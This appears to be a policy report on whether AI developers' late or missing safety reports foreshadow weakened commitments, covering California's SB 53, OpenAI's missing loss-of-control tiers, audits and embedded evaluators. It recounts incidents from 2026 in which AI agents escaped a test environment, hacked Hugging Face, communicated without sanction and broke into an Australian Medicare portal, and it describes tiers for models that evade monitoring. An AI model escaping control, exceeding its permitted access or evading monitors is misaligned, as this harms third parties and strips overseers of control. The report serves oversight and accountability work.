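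Someone who tracked only deadlines would have found no problem with Anthropic in August 2026. A record of filing dates would not show the gap in the contractor filters, which Anthropic itself disclosed. METR's doubts came from examining the company's arguments and non-public evidence.

### How much warning did the lapses give?

The table measures lead time from the first lapse at each company. It includes Anthropic's late tests because people often cite them, although they breached no reporting duty.

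| Company | Lapse | Later weakening or dispute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Framework incomplete, February 2025; revision missing, May 2025 | Model released above its own limit on lying, August 2025 | 6½ months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, March 2025 | Deep Think evaluations disputed, February 2026; no proven breach | 10½ months |
| OpenAI | None possible; the pledge had no report attached | Team promised 20% of computing power dissolved, May 2024 | None |
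| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 system card missing, April 2025 | Framework loosened, April 2025 | 1 day |
| OpenAI | The same | GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards disputed, February 2026 | Almost 10 months |
| Anthropic | Tests three days late, disclosed October 2024 | Test interval lengthened and escape clause widened, October 2024 | None |
| Anthropic | The same | Security footnote loosened, May 2025 | 7 months |
| Anthropic | The same | Pause commitment dropped, February 2026 | 16 months |

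The seven rows with a lapse count as fewer than seven successful predictions. Three of them depend on the same three-day delay at Anthropic, and two depend on the same missing card at OpenAI. One of the later events may not have been a failure, and two came too soon after the lapse for anyone to act.

Anthropic's late tests in 2024 had the longest lead time, but they are the least convincing warning sign of a weakened commitment. Karnofsky had been pushing for the February 2026 rewrite for about a year, and his reasons concerned safeguards that he thought Anthropic could not achieve alone, not test schedules. Anthropic would probably have dropped the pause commitment even if it had finished the tests on time.

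### Did competition cause both?

A company facing close competition has less time to write safety documents and more to lose by holding back a product. Competition could cause both late reports and weaker commitments. If it does, someone who already knew how intense the competition was would learn little from a late report.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two AI policy analysts, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher explains, they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. They made this forecast three months before Anthropic disclosed its late tests, and before the 2025 lapses, so it did not depend on missed paperwork.

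The companies' own rules support the same explanation. Anthropic in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025 each allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a rival had weaker ones. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation, but both mattered more because it had rivals. With no rivals, it could have paused while the evidence was unclear without falling behind.

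Competition explains the weakened commitments better than the lapses. It could explain why Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model card was ready. But if Anthropic is right that its staff used the extra days to improve its late tests, competition does not explain that delay, because a company rushing to market would have cut the tests short. Competition also cannot explain why xAI missed the Seoul deadline, since OpenAI and Google faced the same competition and published their frameworks early. Something particular to xAI, such as a small safety staff or a lack of interest, must have contributed, so its lapse was more informative than the others.

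Lapses are even less useful as predictors because the base rate of weakening is high. Zhu found that most material changes to existing commitments weaken, remove or relocate them. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading developer has a 90% chance of weakening at least one commitment within two years. A lapse with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that chance only to about 95%. To be useful, a lapse would have to predict something rarer, such as a company releasing a model it considers too dangerous.

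These four cases can't show whether late paperwork improves a forecast based on competition, because all four companies had some kind of lapse and later faced a dispute. Critics also picked these companies to examine because something seemed to have gone wrong. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would make a better comparison group, since they signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments and compete in many of the same markets. A researcher could check whether the companies that delivered more of their safety documents on time also weakened fewer of their promises.

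## What have the first legal reporting duties on AI developers shown?

In 2025, Google and OpenAI could each argue that they did not have to publish a safety document for a particular model, because only their own pledges set their obligations. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has set some of them, which makes that argument harder, but disputes have continued. A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law by leaving risk ratings out of its reports, and OpenAI denied it. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems that summer, the law did not require an incident report, so developers had no legal deadline to meet.

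### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed amid industry opposition.

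The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives large developers four main duties:

- Publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and comply with it.
- Publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card that contains this information is enough.
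- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
- Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

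Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Violating any of these rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on the severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Gallagher doubts that this deters a company such as OpenAI, which investors had valued at $730 billion, about 730,000 times the maximum penalty. But because the penalty is so small, a missed report could still reveal something about a company's intentions.

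SB 53 would have settled some of the earlier disputes, because it requires a transparency report by the day of release. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Calling the release "experimental" would have excused the delay only if Google had shared the model primarily to develop or evaluate it. The argument over Deep Think could happen again, because each developer's own framework describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

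Outsiders can see only some of the reports. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, though developers may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so customers and rivals will not be able to tell which company reported late.

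California's checks on compliance are also weak. Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, pointed out that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. But the system for public checks is unfinished, and Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

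### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the act's definitions, duties and penalties at first differed markedly from those in California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, according to the consultancy KPMG.

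The laws still differ in how compliance can be checked. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that New York combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and that Illinois adds audits. An auditor would not have to wait for a watchdog to compare documents before asking whether a company had followed its framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

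Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes as a sign of an emerging consensus. The federal government has opposed state regulation of AI and may try to override all the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". CIO Dive reports that developers can follow a code of practice to meet their duties, and must prepare technical documentation for EU officials to review. Enforcement of the stricter duties begins on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

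OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and EU law. For models under EU law, the company undertakes to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, possibly a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But California requires a transparency report only at release, so the report can become out of date without the company missing a deadline.

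These other laws are too new to have left much of a record. The best-documented cases so far all concern OpenAI.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in late May 2026. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For all but manipulation, it defines three tiers of increasing danger. The tiers for loss of control are:

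| Tier | Ability | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow tests with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including checks on its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

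OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for these models mentioned no tiers in any category. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that the company had broken California law at least three times.

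OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". According to the Midas Project, however, that framework does not assess loss of control, so the system cards did not include the missing rating under another name.

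The text of the new framework gives OpenAI a better defence than the company's reply did, because it does not explicitly commit OpenAI to publishing each model's tier. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It also calls the tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI improving itself. A system card could in principle describe evidence about loss of control without assigning a tier number.

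But this defence works only if the cards contained such evidence. According to its framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for these three models, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment and the results. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its own framework, which the law also forbids. OpenAI would need to show either that the cards included the assessment in some other form or that its qualifying phrases excused the omission. The Midas Project therefore has a serious case, though its case is stronger on the missing assessment than on the missing number.

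Ambiguity, or a lack of coordination between the people who wrote the legal document and those who prepared the system cards, seems at least as likely as concealment to explain the missing tiers. Concealment is usually selective, but OpenAI left out every tier and published an alarming cyber risk rating that would have been more tempting to hide. Low priority is also plausible, since writing down a tier takes little work once the assessment is complete.

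The case also shows how requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can affect what they promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A precise promise now carries legal risk, which a company can mostly avoid by using a phrase such as "where appropriate". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already called its own wording ambiguous in February, when the watchdog said the company had broken the California law with GPT-5.3-Codex. If lawyers respond by removing definite commitments from these frameworks, outsiders will see fewer lapses even if companies' conduct does not improve.

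### Did the gap come before the incidents?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had escaped to the open internet from an internal test environment. OpenAI called the event a potential "warning shot" for loss of control, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI's other serious incident of the summer, at an Australian government portal, became known only in September.

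| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI publishes its tiers for loss of control |
| June | OpenAI releases the GPT-5.6 preview without tiers |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Australian portal |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 without tiers and, on 21 July, discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Australian incident |
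| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra without tiers |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian agency |
| 14 September | Fortune reports the Midas Project's allegation |
| 17 November | California sues OpenAI |

*Events in Australia follow Australian dates, which can be a day ahead of American ones.*

The gap and the incidents overlapped. Although the first system card without a tier appeared three to seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's agents had carried out a months-long breakout before the hack. That breakout probably began around the time OpenAI published the framework, if not earlier, so the missing tier could hardly have predicted it.

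In practice, outsiders had no warning. The Midas Project's allegation became public almost eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Anyone could have noticed the omission in June, but they would have had to closely compare a new system card with a framework only weeks old.

A tier also probably would not have helped. The incidents involved internal systems, and the framework covers models that OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The research agent in the Australian case lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so readers might have learned little about it from an accurate tier for GPT-5.6.

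The September omission is harder to excuse than the one in June. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had publicly described one incident as a potential warning about loss of control and privately documented another, so it should have known that readers would look for an assessment of that risk. But because the omission came after the incidents, it could be evidence of how OpenAI responded to them, not an early sign of them.

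### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September. By Australian dates, 54 days passed between the access and its documented discovery, and another 29 passed before OpenAI notified the agency. A count of 30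 days mixes time zones, because it runs from the American date of discovery, 11 August, to the Australian date of the email.

The two intervals need different explanations. During the first 54 days, OpenAI may not have known there was anything to report. It found the incident in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That reasonably explains the slow discovery, but it also means OpenAI had been running agents that could reach outside systems without detecting such an intrusion when it happened.

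The size of the review does not explain the next 29 days of delay, because by then OpenAI's security team knew which system the agent had entered. The company may have wanted to confirm the details, look for similar cases or take legal advice before contacting a foreign government, but it could still have sent a short preliminary warning. That would have taken little effort, while the delay could have caused harm because the weakness the agent had exploited remained open to others. Services Australia began to fix it only after receiving the email.

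There was also some delay on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI could have chosen a more direct route, but even if it had sent the email promptly, the message might have sat in the same inbox for days.

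If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks. The 54 days before discovery would not have counted, because the period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A company that rarely searches its logs can therefore learn of an intrusion late and still report it on time.

A report to California might not have reached Australia either. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the affected system.

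### Why no incident report was due

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
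3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not count if the developer was running a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

The hacks of summer 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, and the reported damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no injury or other physical harm, but it does require deception of the developer and evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment, as in the Hugging Face incident, is not the same as deceiving the developer, even though agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found an unsanctioned way to communicate. The state said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold,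 according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Medicare incident seems even less likely to qualify, because the agent broke into someone else's system and is not known to have deceived OpenAI.

OpenAI therefore breached no duty under SB 53 by failing to report either incident. Its 29 days of silence towards Australia also broke no legal obligation. Someone tracking only the reports due under SB 53 would have found nothing wrong, even though OpenAI had twice lost control of its agents. The public learned of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

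Because the definition is so narrow, the absence of a report is almost no evidence that a developer will keep its commitments. Suppose that a developer that will keep its main commitment has a 1 percent chance of owing an incident report in a given year, and one that will break it has a 3 percent chance. Even if outsiders could see every report, a year without one would lower the estimated chance that a developer will break its commitment only from 20 percent to 19.7 percent. A report would be much more informative, but it would usually mean that someone had already been hurt.

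The definition has another gap. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading, even though the thief could later misuse the model. SB 53 has a broader definition that includes theft resulting in property damage, but it applies only to a separate chapter on protecting whistleblowers.

Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This duty does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to address that problem separately. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, now says that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. Ziosi expects incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and argues that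 California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones.

One reason for a high reporting threshold is that reports of trivial malfunctions could overwhelm a small office. Another is that companies might stop looking for problems if each discovery created legal work. But incidents in which an agent breaks into another organisation's computers are not trivial, and so far there have been too few to overwhelm anyone.

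### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. The proposal would require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development and to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "expand safeguards".

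The proposed wording would probably cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. It would also address the 54-day interval more directly than a reporting deadline does, because it would require a developer to look for such conduct.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident at least nine days before the request, and the company did not tell Services Australia for almost three more weeks. OpenAI was therefore asking for rules about intrusions into third parties' systems while Services Australia still did not know about the intrusion into its own. The security and policy staff may not have been working together, in which case the request could have been entirely sincere, but it would still be a poor guide to how promptly the company as a whole would report.

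What followed is also hard to interpret. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, for further state laws. OpenAI published it on 9 September, US time, the same day it emailed Services Australia. Support for binding rules is some evidence of willingness, particularly from a company that would have to obey them. But supporting rules is easier than complying with them, and a public request made after an embarrassing incident may also be an attempt to influence rules that the company expects anyway.

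### What California's lawsuit alleges

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026. According to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. Neither accusation concerns a late or missing report.

The charge of deception is the one most closely related to reporting. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, and only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. But a company can make a deceptive claim in an advertisement or an interview as easily as in a system card, and public nuisance is a much older legal concept that doesn't depend on SB 53. The suit therefore doesn't confirm the Midas Project's argument about the missing tiers, even though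 it came nine weeks after that argument became public.

The lawsuit also doesn't show that the missing tiers predicted a failed commitment. Under its framework, OpenAI mainly commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and no court has found that it broke that commitment. The summer's hacks could have led the attorney general to sue even if every system card had included a tier.

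## How could reporting duties be made to give a usable warning?

The wording of a reporting duty largely determines whether missing it reveals anything. California's law, for example, sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents, but outsiders cannot see when the 15 days begin or whether a report arrived. Legislators, and companies that write their own pledges, could choose duties that are more informative when missed.

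### Four features of an informative duty

An informative duty is cheap for the company that owes it, so that a shortage of staff is a poor excuse for missing it.

The duty also needs a fixed date, or a trigger that outsiders can see. Google and OpenAI could each dispute that a report was due in 2025, because the duty depended on what kind of model they had released.

Outsiders should be able to check the report against evidence that the company doesn't control, as scientists checked countries' CFC-11 reports against air samples. Finally, an empty document should not satisfy the duty. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and a record of filing dates alone would have shown the company as on time.

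It is hard to make a report both quick to prepare and substantial. One solution is to ask for a few facts the company already has, such as which tests it ran, on which model version, on what dates and with what results. Copying these into a form takes perhaps an hour, and any blank is obvious. A longer discussion of risk is still worth requiring, but it should have a separate deadline, because a company may legitimately need more time to write it.

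### Three duties that fall short

| Duty | Cheap? | Fixed date? | Checkable by outsiders? | Hard to satisfy with an empty document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Fairly | Yes | Only that it exists | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model (California) | Yes, once the tests are finished | Partly; the developer decides which updates count | Partly; the underlying evidence is private | Partly; a developer can leave out a risk |
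| Report a critical incident within 15 days (California) | Yes | No; the period starts at discovery | No; reports are confidential | Partly; a short description is enough |

Twenty companies had made the Seoul pledge by December 2025, but only twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight signatories had not published one. Four of the twenty had joined after the summit, so some may have had less time. Because so many signatories had no published policy, its absence is weak evidence about any one company. Publication was not much better evidence, since the lowest-scoring framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed earned 8%. The duty would have been more informative if it had required each company to set at least one measurable threshold for each risk and state what it would do on reaching it.

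California's transparency report has a clearer trigger, but OpenAI could publish one without saying how it rated its models for loss of control. A standard form could have a row for every risk in the developer's own framework and allow "not assessed" as an answer. OpenAI would then have had to give a result or admit that it had none. The form could also be due whenever a company announces higher test scores for a model, which would have covered Google's update to Deep Think.

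The main problem with incident reports is that an outsider can't tell whether one is late without knowing when the company discovered the incident. According to CSIS, New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU code set several deadlines based on severity. The problem arises under all of these rules, and a shorter deadline would not solve it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep, so the discovery date may be hard to establish even later.

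Reporting duties would work better if developers had to report regularly, even when nothing had happened. Every three months, each developer could state how many incidents it had investigated, even if there were none, and which period its searches had covered. A missing report would be obvious at once, and a developer that falsely reported zero incidents would have made a definite claim that a whistleblower or the owner of a hacked system could contradict.

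### What a monitor should record

A monitor should record how many days late each report was, what reason the company gave, whether it had missed similar reports before, and whether it later loosened the rule. The monitor should also record who revealed the lapse, since the evidence from American factories suggests that a voluntary admission is a better sign than discovery by outsiders.

The number of days late would be a poor summary of either Anthropic's 2024 tests or the release of GPT-4.1. The entry for Anthropic would record that the tests were three days late, that the company used the extra time for better testing and disclosed the delay itself, and that it later doubled the interval between tests to six months. The entry for GPT-4.1 would record that OpenAI published no system card, saying the model was "not a frontier model", that outsiders noticed the omission, and that OpenAI loosened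 its safety framework the day after the release.

The reasons a company gives for late or missed reports become more useful as they accumulate. One late report blamed on a staff shortage is unremarkable, but a rich company that gives the same reason a third time has had time to hire someone. Different excuses for similar lapses would also be worth questioning.

The monitor should write each entry before anyone knows whether the main commitment will hold, and change it afterwards only to add later events. It should also record every report that arrives on time, because lapses alone are not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

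### Change logs

A change log is a dated list of revisions to a document. A useful one gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They concluded that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat on the commitment.

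Comparing two versions of a policy can show that a company now tests less often, but not why. If the company publishes its reason when it makes the change, outsiders can check that reason later. For example, if it says that longer intervals will allow better tests, they can look a year later at whether the tests improved. A company that gave no reason at the time can later choose whichever explanation fits what happened.

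A company writes its own change log, so the log can be incomplete. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions often left out material changes, and Anthropic described the May 2025 change to its security standard as minor. Monitors therefore need to save every version and make their own comparison.

A commitment can weaken without any change appearing in a log. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If one competitor lowers its safeguards, these companies can lower theirs without changing the text of their commitments. An absolute limit on acceptable risk would make the decline visible, but every company scored below 25% for defining one, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

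### Existing trackers

The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, is the closest thing to a monitor of AI companies' lapses. Gallagher uses its findings to distinguish between companies that evade, ignore or change their rules, which is more informative than a single count of failures.

Watchtower has found things that others overlooked, including the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards. But it belongs to an advocacy group that also campaigns on the cases it records, and several of its entries depend on a disputed reading of a company's policy. Readers should treat those entries as allegations and read the company's reply. Watchtower also leaves out reports that raised no problems.

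Other projects score companies on a wider range of safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six areas, and AI Lab Watch has published similar ratings. Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks, but in more detail, making 780 judgements with supporting quotations. Repeating such scores could show whether policies are getting weaker. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and a tracker that relies on public documents will have the same limitation.

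### Filing on time and saying less

The main objection is that companies will adapt to whatever outsiders watch. Suppose, as before, that 2 in 100 willing companies and 20 in 100 unwilling ones miss an easy report, a likelihood ratio of 10. Newspapers then begin to publish a table of late filers, so the unwilling companies set reminders and only 3 in 100 of them miss the report. The ratio falls to 1.5, although no company has become more willing to keep its main commitment.

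Companies can also make a report safer to publish by making its contents less precise. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and the public statement was not false. But readers learned much less from that statement than they would have from the number.

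One response is to choose some reports at random and have an auditor check the evidence behind them, so that a company cannot know in advance which reports will be checked. If each of four quarterly reports has a one-in-five chance of an audit, a company that hides the same problem all year has a 59 percent chance of facing at least one. If an audit finds the problem only half the time, the chance of discovery falls to 34 percent, which is still a considerable risk to take to avoid an embarrassing disclosure.

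Audits work best on plain facts. An auditor with access to the logs could have checked whether Anthropic's biological weapons filters were running on its contractors' platforms. A statement that risk is low is much harder to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

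Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its legal compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She would prefer a system like the one in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. She also reports the opposing view that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. Standard forms would avoid some of this dispute, because legislators can require a company to publish its test results without deciding what result is safe.

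California has begun to prepare for audits but does not yet require developers to have them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes one law that creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and another that will require auditors to register from 2029.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing outside researchers inside a company could reveal more than an occasional audit. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or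 competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this evidence and publish their conclusions.

The arrangement helps only if enough of what the evaluators learn reaches someone who can act on it. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment, but METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see roughly how much was missing.

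OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The terms were narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
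- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

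Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

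The ban on publishing results about internal models is particularly important because the hacks of summer 2026 involved internal systems. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, the board's committee would learn about it but the public would not. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a long one could use up the warning's lead time.

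The assessors' right to describe the restrictions placed on them may prove as useful as their findings. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this disclosure "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. A refusal may have a good security reason, but a monitor could still record its date and explanation, as it would for a late report. OpenAI would find it hard to hide a refusal because the assessor would write the record.

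### Penalties that suppress reports

An economic model shows how heavy penalties for late reports, meant to make companies take the deadline seriously, can backfire. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell analysed a regulator that catches violators only some of the time. They showed that it can do better by also letting violators report themselves in return for a guaranteed penalty much smaller than the one they would otherwise risk. The regulator then saves the cost of finding those who come forward.

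Suppose 50 companies each have an incident that breaks a rule. The regulator would discover one in ten and fine each company it caught $1 million, so staying silent costs a company $100,000 on average. If the regulator instead charges $95,000 to any company that reports itself, a company that cares only about its average cost will report. It still has almost as much reason to prevent incidents, but the regulator now learns of all 50 instead of 5.

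A fine for late reports can make concealing an incident cheaper than reporting it. Suppose the fine adds $200,000. A company that misses the deadline by one day would then pay $295,000 to report, while silence would still cost $100,000 on average. Even if it was late only because its lawyers were disorganised, it now has a reason not to report at all.

The regulator can avoid this in two ways. It can keep the total penalty for a late report below the average cost of silence, for example by charging $40,000 for a punctual report and $1,000 more for each day of delay, up to $90,000. Or it can find more of the incidents that companies hide. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 40 percent, silence would cost $400,000 on average, and even the company facing a $295,000 bill would do better to report.

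Companies also consider the business they could lose by reporting. If a public report would lose a company $150,000 in business, the company in the first example would stay silent even if the regulator didn't fine it for what it reported. For a leading AI company, bad publicity probably matters far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million. Confidentiality reduces the damage from reporting, but it also deprives the public of the warning. If companies filed quarterly returns, the state could publish only whether each one filed on time, which would expose missed or late returns without revealing whether a company had an incident.

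### Who acts on a warning?

Small violations of arms control treaties have seldom led to punishment. In the handful of cases that researchers have compared across the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, every small violation led to consultation and cooperation, even where the treaty prescribed a stronger response. South Korea's undeclared experiments are one example. Large violations did lead to the responses the treaties prescribed. But the permanent members of the UN Security Council and their allies were largely immune from punishment, whatever the scale of the violation. In April 2017, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution on the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

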